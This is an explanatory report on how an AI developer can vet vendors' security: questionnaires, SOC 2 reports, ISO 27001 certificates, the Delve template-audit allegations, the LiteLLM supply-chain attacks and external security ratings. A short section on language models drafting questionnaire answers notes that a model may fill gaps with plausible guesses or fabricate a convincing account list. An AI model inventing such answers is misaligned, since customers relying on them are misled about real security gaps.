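For multi-factor login, Marsh McLennan found a ratio of 1.25 for requiring it on all remote logins, but 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most critical data and systems. Companies that said yes to either of the last two questions had slightly more incidents. For companies that said yes to all three, the ratio was 1.44. Marsh McLennan concluded that multi-factor login helps only when a company applies it broadly, which is plausible and fits Larkfield's forgotten account. But companies that attract more attacks may also be more likely to protect their administrators'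 accounts, which would lower the ratio even if the protection worked.

False answers would also lower the ratios. Suppose multi-factor login halves the chance of an incident, from 10% to 5%, but half of the companies that say they enforce it don't. The "yes" group would then have a rate of 7.5%, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.33. A low ratio can therefore come from a weak control or from false answers, and we can't tell which from claims data alone.

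The analysts looked at each question separately, but a company that enforces secure settings probably takes other precautions too. The high ratios are therefore better evidence that some answers help identify safer companies than that the individual controls make companies safer. Marsh McLennan also published no sample size or margins of error, and the 5.58 depends on the 4% of companies that said no.

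Later results suggest that customers should ask how thoroughly a vendor applies a control. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of workstations and laptops running intrusion-detection software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Phishing-resistant multi-factor login was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than ordinary multi-factor login. These differences are modest, but a yes-or-no question about either control would not reveal them.

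A more direct test would compare vendors' answers with what an inspector then finds. Nobody seems to have published a large comparison for commercial questionnaires, although the US Defense Department found contractors' self-assessments too unreliable to accept on their own.

### Language models that write and read the answers

Many vendors now have a language model draft their answers, often from old questionnaires and internal policies. This saves a lot of repetitive work but makes detailed answers much less reassuring. Writing a paragraph on each of 321 questions used to take people who knew the systems many hours. A model can do it quickly even for a careless vendor, and it may fill gaps in the old answers with plausible guesses.

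Customers also use models to read the answers. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) tests several models as assessors of a business partner's security. The researchers wrote the partner's answers, imitating past assessments in which partners were generally positive about their security but admitted some limitations. In one answer, the partner says it has a secure configuration process for all its systems, based on a recognised framework. A model can judge from the text whether this addresses the question, but not whether the partner applies the process to every system.

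Models are more useful for comparing documents. The HECVAT team has tried using one to compare the same vendor's forms from different years, according to EDUCAUSE's *Coming in January* (2024). Shared Assessments included automated comparison in the web version of SIG that it launched in March 2026. A model could also look for contradictions between a questionnaire and an audit report. These comparisons would help with the staff shortage that the university officials described, because a person would need to read only the answers that had changed or conflicted.

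However, if Larkfield's model writes the answers and the developer's model reads them, nobody at Larkfield may ever ask the engineer about exempt accounts. The questionnaire would then be much less likely to lead Larkfield to fix problems. Larkfield could avoid this by giving its model read-only access to the login system, so that the model lists the current exempt accounts instead of rewording last year's answer. The developer would still want the list to come directly from the login system, because a model can fabricate a convincing one.

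## What SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates attest

The main advantage of SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates over questionnaires is that an auditor can inspect the vendor's systems directly. For example, an auditor can check the accounts in the login system instead of relying on a list that a language model could have fabricated. The value of either document depends on which systems the auditor examined and how thoroughly.

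### How a SOC 2 report works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 reports for companies that handle other companies' data. Vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified", but Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, objects to the phrase in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. A SOC 2 report contains the opinion of a licensed accountant, who must reach reasonable assurance, the same high but not absolute level required in an audit of financial statements.

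The auditor judges the vendor's controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria. These fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. The vendor chooses which categories to include, and security is the usual minimum. An AI developer should normally want confidentiality too, because its criteria cover identifying confidential material, such as a grading guide, and destroying it when the work ends.

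The SOC 2 criteria are goals, and the vendor chooses the controls to meet them. For example, one criterion calls for restricted access to protected information but does not specify multi-factor login. The auditor decides whether the vendor's controls give reasonable assurance that it kept its commitments to customers and met its own requirements for the system. Two vendors with very different security can therefore both get clean opinions.

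A report usually has four parts:

- the auditor's opinion
- a signed assertion by the vendor's managers that their description is accurate and their controls worked
- management's description of the system, including its boundaries and the people and software it depends on
- a list of controls, with the auditor's test of each one and the result

Vendors may add a fifth part, often to explain a failed control, but the auditor gives no opinion on it.

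In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the vendor had suitably designed controls in place on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually three to 12 months. If Larkfield set up a procedure on Monday for closing departing doctors' accounts within one business day, it could get a clean Type 1 opinion on that procedure on Tuesday. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would need to pick some doctors who had left and check when Larkfield closed their accounts.

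Auditors rarely check every case. If 600 doctors left during the period and Larkfield closed 30 of their accounts late, an auditor who picked 25 of the 600 at random would have about a 27% chance of picking none of the late ones, and the report would then show no problem. Reading the login system's records also gives much stronger evidence than asking a manager whether she closes accounts on time. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that rushed auditors may rely too heavily on asking.

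When a test finds that a control failed, the auditor records an exception, which does not necessarily change the overall opinion. If Larkfield closed one account late but nobody had used it, the auditor could still give a clean (unqualified) opinion. A qualified opinion means that the vendor met the criteria except in some stated respect. An auditor can also give an adverse opinion if the problems are widespread, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. Because some auditors are stricter than others, a vendor with a qualified report may be safer than one with a clean report.

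Customers are responsible for some controls. For instance, Larkfield can offer a central login, but the developer has to switch it on and tell Larkfield when the developer's employees leave. The report lists these as complementary user entity controls, and the auditor assumes that customers carry them out.

Vendors can also leave their subcontractors' controls out of the examination, which is called carving them out. If Larkfield carves out its cloud host, the auditor tests only how Larkfield uses and supervises the host. The developer would need the host's own report to learn about the host's security.

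### Larkfield's report, line by line

Larkfield's payroll application, Larkfield Pay, calculates what each doctor has earned. Customers log in to approve the doctors' hours. In June, Larkfield sends the developer a Type 2 report with these lines:

| Line in the report | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|
| System: Larkfield Pay | The auditor examined the payroll application. The platform on which doctors read users' conversations is a different system. |
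| Category: security | The auditor did not apply the confidentiality criteria. |
| Period: January 1 to March 31 | There is no evidence about April onwards, when Larkfield was hiring hundreds of doctors a month. |
| Opinion: the controls operated effectively in all material respects | This is a clean opinion, but only on Larkfield Pay. |
| The description excludes the cloud host's controls | The developer needs the host's report as well. |
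| Customers must tell Larkfield when someone who approves hours leaves | If the developer forgets, a former employee may keep access. |
| Access ends within one business day of departure. Inspected 25 of 210 departures; in one, access ended after nine days | The auditor looked at real cases. The same staff may close accounts on the other platform, but nobody tested that. |
| Employees log in with a second factor. Inspected settings; no exceptions | The test covered people. Larkfield's exempt service account, which a program uses to copy the doctors' work, was outside it. |
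| Staff follow the incident plan. No incidents occurred, so operation not tested | Larkfield has a plan. Nobody knows from this report whether it works. |

Larkfield's salesman could truthfully say that the company has a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report, and everything in the report could be accurate and every test honestly performed. The developer would discover that the report leaves out the platform that will hold its data only by searching the system description for it.

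Larkfield may not have intended to mislead anyone. Its payroll system is small, stable and cheap to audit, while its engineers change the other platform every week. The developer could ask Larkfield to include that platform in its next audit, but a new Type 2 report would need at least a few months of evidence. Until then, the developer would have to keep the conversations on its own platform.

A report's dates matter even when the auditor examined the right system. For the time since the audit period ended, vendors often provide a bridge letter stating that nothing important has changed. The auditor does not check this letter, so it is the vendor's own claim, like a questionnaire answer.

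### How ISO 27001 certification works

ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the processes an organisation uses to find and treat its security risks, check the results and correct what went wrong. It concerns how an organisation manages security more than how secure any particular server is.

An organisation seeking ISO 27001 certification first defines the scope, which might be the whole company or one office. It then assesses its risks, chooses controls and compares them with the standard's reference list, which has 93 controls in the 2022 edition. In a Statement of Applicability, it records which controls it considers necessary, why it needs them and whether it has implemented them. It must also justify leaving out any of the 93.

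A certification body then audits the organisation in two stages. Auditors first review its documents and readiness, then check a sample of its work through interviews, records and observation. The organisation must correct any major failure before it receives a certificate. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal.

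National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check that certification bodies are competent and impartial. But a company can buy a certificate from an unaccredited body.

A certified company can knowingly keep a weakness. Larkfield might record its exempt service account as a risk, estimate that an attack is unlikely, and have the responsible manager accept the risk. If that decision followed Larkfield's own rules for accepting risk, the auditor might have no reason to withhold the certificate. The process would still have helped, because someone at Larkfield would have known about the account.

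Customers usually see less of an ISO 27001 audit than of a SOC 2 audit. The certificate is often a single page that gives the scope and refers to a version of the Statement of Applicability, while a SOC 2 Type 2 report lists each test and its result. The developer should ask for that statement, though Larkfield may want to keep some of it confidential.

Corporate Compliance Insights describes a SOC 2 Type 2 report as confirmation that specific controls within a set scope worked during a set period. Neither this report nor an ISO 27001 certificate attests that a vendor is secure. An auditor can confirm that Larkfield installs its updates on time, but an intruder may use a flaw that has no update or attack a system outside the audit.

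### The vendor pays the auditor

The vendor chooses and pays the auditor and has a large influence on the scope of the audit. The developer relies on the result but is not the auditor's client. An auditor who reports many exceptions may lose work to one who reports none, particularly if customers ask only whether the vendor has a report.

Auditors of financial statements have the same conflict, but SOC 2 audits often also involve an intermediary. Dozens of software companies now help vendors collect evidence for an audit, and some refer their customers to networks of small accounting firms, according to the February 2026 article in the Journal of Accountancy. Some promise results in weeks or even hours. The software can save time by pulling evidence straight from a vendor's systems. But an auditor who annoys an intermediary may lose hundreds of referrals, rather than the one fee lost by annoying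 a single vendor.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, one of these software companies, started in 2023 and raised $32 million in July 2025. In late December 2025, hundreds of its customers received an email saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports open to the public. Delve's chief executive admitted the exposure and blamed human error, but called the email's claims of fraudulent audits false.

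In March 2026 an anonymous writer whose employer had been a Delve customer published an analysis of the leaked files under the name DeepDelver (*Delve*, 2026). The writer counted 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2, and alleged that Delve had generated the reports from a template, including the parts that only an independent auditor may write.

The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, which is weak evidence by itself because small software companies use similar tools and may describe them in similar words. The matching test results are much harder to explain. All 259 Type 2 reports marked the same four controls as impossible to test, because the company supposedly had no security incidents, no cyber incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers. The same word was even missing from the text each time. One of the four controls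 required cyber insurance. It was marked untestable because there had supposedly been no cyber incidents, but an auditor could have tested it by asking to see the policy.

If each company had a 90% chance of losing no customers during its three-month period, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about one in 700 billion. If each company's chance were 99%, it would be about 7%.

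DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the customer had described its business or signed anything. At least one generated report was for a company whose name had been typed as "g". IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also reports allegations that some conclusions existed before the observation period had ended.

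Other allegations depend more on DeepDelver's own account. DeepDelver says that Delve supplied ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place, and marked training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither. DeepDelver also says a contact at a certification firm offered to arrange both a SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certification for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for under 20 hours of work on two audits. DeepDelver chose not to publish the messages about this offer.

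Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company conducts audits or issues reports. Delve says it gives customers a draft to edit, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It says customers can bring their own auditor. It also says that similar wording is normal because companies adopt standard sets of controls, and that the board minutes and other forms are templates that customers must correct.

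That explains why the lists of controls look alike, but not why 259 companies had identical results. DeepDelver compared some of the leaked drafts with the final reports and says that the only difference for one company, Ziina, was the auditor's digital signature. This weakens any argument by Delve that the leaked files were only drafts and that auditors replaced the placeholder results after doing their tests. The evidence is strong for the reports DeepDelver compared but weaker for the rest of Delve's customers, of whom the company says it has more than 1,700.

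Auditors who issued reports with identical text might still have tested each company and left the template unchanged. But a customer could not learn the results from such a report, so it would be almost as useless as one issued without testing.

On March 24, Delve offered its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, TechInformed reported. In early April, its founders said that a malicious actor had bought its services under false pretences and taken internal data for a smear campaign, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. Their account could be true even if the leaked reports are genuine.

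Delve and the start-up investor Y Combinator then parted ways. Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes Delve's chief executive apologising and promising a new network of auditors. The split is poor evidence about the audits, because DeepDelver had just published a separate allegation that Delve had broken an open-source company's software licence.

Some companies that had received Delve-linked reports from their vendors asked for independent verification before relying on them. No court, state accountancy board or other public authority appears to have ruled on the allegations by early December 2026. The AICPA has warned about template reports in general and changed how it reviews auditors, but it has not announced any finding about Delve.

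### Would honest reports have protected LiteLLM?

LiteLLM makes open-source software that lets an application reach many companies' AI models through one connection. The company said on its website that it had SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the earlier certification work.

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes. That was long enough for the attack to reach other companies, including the data-labelling platform Mercor.

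The attack on LiteLLM probably came through another company's software, so the certificates may not be to blame. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the university METU to its users, repeats LiteLLM's belief that the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release process. According to Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, an automated attack on Trivy stole an access token on February 28. Trivy's maker did not remove all of the intruders' access, and a criminal group used what was left three weeks later.

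An honest auditor would have tested the controls that LiteLLM listed. For software releases, this often means checking that a second person approved each of a sample of past changes. LiteLLM could have passed that test perfectly and still been breached, because the attackers apparently didn't need anyone to approve a change. The auditor might also have checked that LiteLLM scanned its software for flaws. LiteLLM did, but the attackers got in through the scanner.

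A very good auditor could have asked which programs in LiteLLM's release process could read its PyPI publishing credentials, and whether LiteLLM restricted each program to a known version. The trust services criteria allow such questions but do not require them. So an honest report probably would not have prevented the compromise, although an unusually thorough one might have.

After the March attack, LiteLLM built a new release process with isolated environments and stronger security checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026). On October 21, the company's release process built, signed and published another malicious version, and LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that the earlier hardening did not prevent it. Engineers who had just been through one attack couldn't stop the next, so it seems unlikely that an auditor checking a sample of old approvals would have stopped the first.

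LiteLLM had meanwhile turned to Vanta, another compliance software company, and begun looking for independent auditors (Dholakia, *LiteLLM + Vanta*). It has since obtained a new report, which it says an independent auditor validated (LiteLLM, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*). It is unclear whether that audit finished before the October compromise, so the compromise can't fairly be counted as a failure of the new auditor.

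If the earlier reports were unreliable, they could still have harmed customers by persuading them to choose LiteLLM without asking more questions. But anyone can install the free version in seconds, and an engineer who does so is unlikely to request a SOC 2 report first. In March, the official packaged version of LiteLLM's proxy protected its users from the malicious releases because it used fixed versions of its components.

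### Do careless companies seek certificates?

When auditors are lenient, companies with a certificate can be less secure on average than companies without one, a problem economists call adverse selection. A careless company can then get a certificate as easily as a careful one, and it may have more reason to buy one because it has less other evidence to show its customers.

The best-known evidence comes from consumer websites. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared sites displaying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with other sites, using automated tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. About 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained among complex commercial sites. BBBOnLine, a rival seal with somewhat stricter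 requirements, did not show the same pattern.

A hypothetical market of 1,000 vendors, 200 of them careless, shows why strictness matters so much. 80% of the careless vendors apply for a certificate, but only 40% of the careful ones do, because many of the rest already have a good reputation.

| | Careless share of certified vendors | Careless share of uncertified vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor passes everyone | 33% | 8% |
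| Auditor fails four-fifths of careless applicants and no careful ones | 9% | 26% |

The same vendors apply in both cases. The strict auditor's certificate is a useful sign, but a customer would do better to choose a vendor with no certificate than one certified by the lenient auditor.

Edelman's result probably doesn't carry over directly to SOC 2. TRUSTe aimed its seal at consumers, who could not read a detailed account of what it had checked. Large business customers often insist on a SOC 2 report, so careful vendors need one too. If nearly every vendor has a report, having one reveals very little about whether a vendor is careful. Adverse selection may then occur in the choice of auditor, with careless vendors drawn to the firms that find the fewest faults.

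### Checks on the auditors

The accounting profession checks the quality of firms' work mainly through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm examine its work. If a firm performs SOC 2 audits, its review must include at least some of them, according to the AICPA. CalCPA's *Peer Review Annual Report 2025* explains that reviews take place every three years and each covers one year of work. A firm could therefore sign hundreds of poor reports before a reviewer saw any of them.

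Until recently, a peer reviewer might have looked at only one SOC 2 file, and a template report can seem normal until it is compared with another. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes advice issued in May that one file is often not enough. Where there are warning signs, such as implausibly quick audits, reviewers may compare about five files. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the audits do not meet professional standards. From June 1, AICPA staff also planned to contact reviewers before they examined firms with SOC 2 work.

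This should catch a firm that copies everything. It would work less well against a firm that copies a fifth of its reports, because a reviewer who picked five at random would have only about a 26% chance of getting at least two copies. Peer review also misses accountants who never enrol in it and people who falsely claim to be licensed. Pawlicki says both groups break state law if they sign fraudulent reports, but a state board has to discover the violation before it can act.

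Accreditation plays a similar role for ISO 27001. An accreditation body can watch a certification body's auditors at work and suspend its accreditation if they do badly. Customers can check in a few minutes whether a certification body is accredited, which would at least expose a certificate from an unaccredited seller. But accreditation bodies also review only a sample of the work, and the certification bodies they oversee pay their fees.

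The threat of a lawsuit or a lost licence gives auditors another reason to be careful, though a weaker one for a tiny firm without a large firm's reputation and assets. A vendor's customer may also struggle to sue an auditor it never hired.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, a mild punishment at less than $200 per missed check.

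The developer can better protect itself by reading the report instead of accepting the badge. DeepDelver's employer found that quite a few large customers never opened its SOC 2 report. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, which the company could not honestly provide, so it lost several deals. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that simple follow-up questions can expose a hollow report.

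A reader can find some problems just by comparing the management statement in a report with its list of tests. According to DeepDelver, managers at Duos Edge, another Delve customer, stated that their audit covered all five trust services categories, but the tests covered only security.

For Larkfield, the developer should first check that the report's description names the system that will hold its data. If it does, the developer should check how the auditor tested the most important controls and whether those tests seem to fit a company with thousands of doctors working from home. The developer should also look up the auditor's licence and ask for its latest peer review. A developer with many vendors may hold several reports from the same auditor and can compare them as a peer reviewer would.

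## Security ratings made from outside the vendor's network

Firms such as Bitsight, SecurityScorecard and Black Kite can rate a vendor's security without its help, even if the vendor declines to share its SOC 2 report. Questionnaires, the older method, need people to write and read the answers, while a rating firm can recheck hundreds of vendors every month with little extra work. The research firm Forrester (2021) found that customers mainly use ratings to vet outside companies and to track their own scores.

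### How firms compute a rating

A rating firm first has to work out which parts of the internet belong to the vendor. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) describes how Bitsight did this. A researcher found each company's main web domain, looked up its subsidiaries in financial filings, and searched the registries that record who holds each block of internet addresses. A second researcher checked the result. By 2015 Bitsight had mapped 1.8 billion addresses and could observe 36,982 organisations.

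The firm then scans those addresses. Bitsight tried 250 ports, the numbered entry points that different services use, about once a month. Some services are a bad sign in themselves, such as a database that accepts connections from anywhere, or Telnet, an old remote-control service that sends passwords unencrypted. If a server offers encryption, the scanner records whether the method is weak and whether the certificate has expired. Many servers also reveal which version of their software they run, which the firm can check against lists of known flaws.

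Rating firms find infections differently. A computer in a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) contacts its controller for instructions, often at web addresses that the malware generates by formula. Anubis Networks, which supplied Bitsight's infection data, worked out the formulas, registered some of the addresses and logged every machine that connected to them. A connection from Larkfield's office would suggest that a computer there had malware. Black Kite's *Review on 3rd Party Cyber Risk Assessment and Scoring Tools* (2018) lists hacker forums, black markets and social media as other places where firms look for signs of trouble.

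Finally, the firm grades each kind of finding, weights the grades and adds them up. Bitsight's scores run from 250 to 900, while SecurityScorecard uses letters from A to F and numbers from 0 to 100 (Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues, *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, 2021). The firms keep much of the data and many of the weights private.

### What a scan cannot see

Larkfield's doctors work from home, using internet addresses that belong to their broadband providers, so if malware infected a doctor's laptop, Larkfield's rating would probably stay the same. A rating firm might find the doctor's stolen password for sale, but it would need a clue, such as a Larkfield email address, to connect it to Larkfield. The firm also couldn't tell how Larkfield vets or trains its doctors.

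Internal access rights are just as hard to see from outside. No external scan would find Larkfield's exempt service account or show who can open the developer's grading guide. A scan may also miss an intruder who uses a valid password.

A scan of a vendor's network can miss data that the vendor keeps in another company's cloud. Scale AI's publicly accessible project files were on Google's servers, so a scan of Scale AI's own network would have missed them, and a scan of Google's would have found nothing wrong. Edwards and colleagues warn that heavy use of cloud services can shrink the part of a company that a rating firm sees. A small vendor that rents all its computing systems may get a good rating mainly because there is little to scan.

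A monthly scan would almost certainly have missed the malicious versions of LiteLLM published in March. They were online for less than an hour, and they ran inside companies' systems, beyond the reach of an outside scan.

Customers can also test some of a vendor's security from outside by planting canary tokens, which are pieces of bait, such as unique web addresses, that alert their owner when somebody uses them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes planting them in two million prompts to AI services. The tokens revealed three breaches at AI providers, theft of prompts, and providers that ignored settings against retaining data. A developer could plant similar bait in the files it sends to Larkfield. An alert would be strong evidence of a leak, but the lack of one would prove little, because a thief might never use the bait.

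### Do ratings predict breaches?

To show that a rating predicts breaches, researchers have to measure companies first and count breaches afterwards. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) did this with 258 measurements of each organisation's network, taken from outside. Five covered misconfigurations, one the network's size, and the rest spam, phishing and scanning traffic from the network over the previous two months.

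Researchers trained a model on the earlier half of more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents and tested it on the later half. It caught 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The results held up for forecasts as much as a year ahead. The most useful individual measurements tracked how malicious traffic rose and fell over time, which suggests that how fast an organisation cleans up is a better predictor than how many mistakes a scanner finds on one day.

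The US National Science Foundation and Department of Homeland Security helped pay for the work. Two of the seven authors had ties to QuadMetrics, a private company.

A customer should probably expect worse than 90% in practice. Most of the incidents were attacks on websites, which are the part of a company that is easiest to scan from outside. The comparison group was drawn at random from about 2.9 million holders of internet addresses, many of them presumably tiny. Telling a large bank from an obscure small network is easier than telling a careless labelling firm from a careful one.

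Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (October 2022) tests ratings in a way that is closer to how customers use them. The broker took companies' Bitsight ratings at the start of each year from 2018 to 2021, then counted the malicious attacks that led to an insurance claim or notice during that year. The study covered about 12,000 companies and almost 16,000 company-years, and 2.35% of the company-years had an incident.

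| Bitsight rating at start of year | Likelihood of an incident, compared with 750 or more |
|---|---|
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

The ratings do predict incidents, and a fivefold difference is large enough to be useful. But 2.35% of 16,000 is only about 376 incidents, and Marsh McLennan did not publish how many fell in each band, so the figure for the lowest band could be quite imprecise. The ratios are also not adjusted for company size. Large companies may have more incidents and also lower ratings, because they have more machines in which a scanner can find faults.

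The overall rating was the fifth-best predictor in the study. The best was how quickly a company patched its systems, followed by whether its computers ran up-to-date browsers and operating systems. Bitsight planned to correct its formula, which gave the strongest measures less weight than some weaker ones. A customer who can see the separate grades should therefore look at them as well as the overall rating.

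Bitsight (2022) called the study independent. Marsh McLennan ran the analysis without showing Bitsight its claims data, but the two companies were already partners. InsuranceNewsNet's *BitSight and Marsh McLennan collaborate to bolster organizations cybersecurity performance* describes an earlier agreement for the broker to use Bitsight's ratings with its clients and for the two to do joint research. Bitsight's help page, *Marsh McLennan Study*, also overstates the scale. It describes a comparison of 365,000 organisations, which is the number in the data Bitsight supplied, but Marsh McLennan could match only about 12,000 of them to its insurance records.

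*Risky Business* is weaker evidence about breaches. Edwards and colleagues compared scan results with botnet infections from the same year, 2015, so they found a correlation but did not predict later infections. Bitsight supplied the data and employed one of the three authors at the time.

File sharing over BitTorrent had the strongest link with infections, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlations for encryption faults and risky services were all below 0.2. The paper estimates that organisations that allow file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee as those that don't. In its equation, that ratio compares no sharing with one shared file per employee, which is extremely high. Nine-tenths of the sharing organisations had fewer than 0.02 files per employee, and at 0.02 the equation gives a ratio of about 12.

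Some of that link may be direct, because shared files often contain malware. The rest may come from a common cause, since a company that doesn't stop staff from sharing films at work may not be good at finding infections either. A common cause is enough to make a rating informative, but it also means that a vendor could fix the faults a scanner detects without becoming much safer.

### Disagreements and wrong ratings

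Rating firms can give the same organization quite different scores, which suggests that the ratings don't measure security precisely. In a study partly funded by the National Science Foundation, Keskin and colleagues asked ten firms to rate their own university, the University at Albany. Four agreed to do it for free. The researchers divided each score by the highest possible one and got 57% for FICO, 60–63% for Bitsight, 68% for RiskRecon and 80% for ComplyScore.

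These percentages aren't quite comparable, because the scales start at different points. Bitsight's lowest score is 250, so the university was only 45–49% of the way up that scale. RiskRecon's scale starts at 1, which puts the university at 64%. ComplyScore's 80% was only a preliminary score, and its full method relies heavily on what the vendor says about itself.

The other three firms agreed much more closely on the university's standing. FICO called it high risk, Bitsight put it in the bottom 30% of its sector and RiskRecon in the bottom 20%. One university is too small a sample to establish how often firms agree, but the example suggests that a customer should compare vendors using one firm's ratings rather than mix scores from several.

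Rating firms can also disagree about the underlying facts. CyberCompare, which advises companies on buying security products, asked several of them to scan the same test domain and found that their results differed significantly.

Many rating errors arise in working out which internet addresses belong to a vendor. Liu and colleagues studied an attack on the website of Mansfield, Ohio, which rented space from Linode, a hosting company. They couldn't separate the city's systems from those of Linode's other customers, so they used the average for Linode's whole network. A rating firm that did the same could lower a careful vendor's score because of infections on other customers' systems.

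Suppose a firm lowers Larkfield's rating because of an infected computer at an IP address that Larkfield gave up last year. Larkfield can settle that with a registry record. A finding that its server runs old software would be harder to dispute if Larkfield had installed a security fix that left the version number unchanged. The rating firm would have to test for the flaw, ask for evidence from inside Larkfield's network, or take Larkfield's word for it, which would make that part of the independent rating a self-attestation.

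A mistake in a rating can hurt a vendor's chances of getting insurance as well as lose it a customer. Hinton (2026), in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*, reports that some insurers use a minimum Black Kite score to decide whether to cover a company at all. That gives vendors a good reason to fix real problems, but also to hide them, for instance by moving a server behind another company's network, where the scanner can't identify its software.

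### What a flag means when breaches are rare

Even a very accurate rating produces mostly false alarms if few vendors have breaches. Suppose a developer has 500 vendors and 3% of them, or 15, will have a breach this year. A rating as good as Liu and colleagues' model would flag 90% of these, or 13 or 14 vendors. It would also wrongly flag 10% of the other 485, or 48 or 49 vendors. Of the roughly 62 vendors flagged, only about 22% would have a breach.

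Dropping all 62 would be a mistake, since 48 of them would have had no breach and their replacements might be no better. It would also be impractical for most customers. Mastercard, which owns RiskRecon, says on its page *Third-party risk management* that 99.5% of organisations have at least one vendor with a D or an F.

The rating is much more useful for deciding which vendors to check first. A flagged vendor has a 22% chance of a breach, compared with about 0.3% for the others. If the developer has time to examine only 62 vendors closely, choosing the flagged ones would cover 13 or 14 of the coming breaches, instead of about two with a random choice.

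The advantage would be smaller if the worst-rated fifth of vendors were only four times as likely to suffer a breach as the rest, which is closer to what Marsh McLennan found. The table also assumes that a close examination costs $10,000 and prevents a quarter of the breaches at the vendors examined.

| | Rating as good as Liu and colleagues' | Weaker rating | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors examined | 62 | 100 | 62 |
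| Of these, would suffer a breach | 13.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Share of examinations aimed at the right vendor | 22% | 7.5% | 3% |
| Breaches at vendors not examined | 1.5 | 7.5 | 13.1 |
| Cost per breach prevented | $184,000 | $533,000 | $1.3 million |

The weaker rating is still worth using if a breach costs the developer more than $533,000, but it misses half of breaches. A good rating therefore doesn't justify skipping other checks, particularly for a vendor like Larkfield that holds users' medical conversations. For a firm that labels public photographs, a rating and a short questionnaire would probably be enough.

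The developer can also change the threshold for flagging a vendor. At a stricter threshold, Liu and colleagues correctly flagged 80% of victims and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Applied to the same 500 vendors, those rates would produce 36 flags, a third of them correct, and miss three breaches. This threshold would suit a team that can examine only a few dozen vendors a year.

### Black Kite's scan of AI companies

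In November, Black Kite (2026) released a report on the AI supply chain, for which it scanned 18,160 AI suppliers from outside their networks. It flagged at least one critical unpatched flaw at 34.2% of them, or about 6,200. Most were small, and nearly half of those with a known headcount had ten or fewer employees. Black Kite sells ratings and recommends continuous monitoring, so it benefits from alarming results, but its research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, was fairly open with Hinton about the scan's limits.

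The 34.2% comes from matching software versions against lists of known flaws. Black Kite did not test whether an attacker could use the flaws, and some companies may have installed fixes that leave the version number unchanged. Dikbiyik called a finding "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

Black Kite did go further with one flaw, Rapid Reset, which lets an attacker knock a web service offline. Version numbers pointed to 2,902 companies. The flaw matters only if a particular feature is on, so Black Kite tested for the feature:

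- 963 companies had it on
- 1,059 had it off on every system that Black Kite checked
- 880 sat behind content delivery networks, which pass on web traffic for other companies, and Black Kite couldn't tell

So the version number was misleading at just over half of the companies where Black Kite could check. We can't just halve the 34.2%, because other flaws may not depend on an optional feature, and a company with several flagged flaws still counts if only one is real. For flaws that a scan can see, the true share is probably below 34.2%, but nobody knows by how much.

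Attackers may also never exploit a real critical flaw. In May, Black Kite (2026) reported that only 58 of the more than 48,000 software flaws published in 2025 posed a genuine threat to companies' supply chains. More worryingly, about 9.8% of the AI suppliers in the November scan had a flaw on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Without Rapid Reset, which doesn't expose data, the share falls to 5.5%, or 1,001 companies, and a developer worried about theft should start with those.

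The scan does not show that AI companies are worse at patching than similar-sized companies in other industries, because Black Kite did not compare them. Slow patching is widespread. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that at 1,293 firms, 86% to 97% of unfixed critical and high-severity flaws had been open for more than 90 days. OpenAI allows its vendors 60 days, although the figure leaves out flaws that firms fixed quickly.

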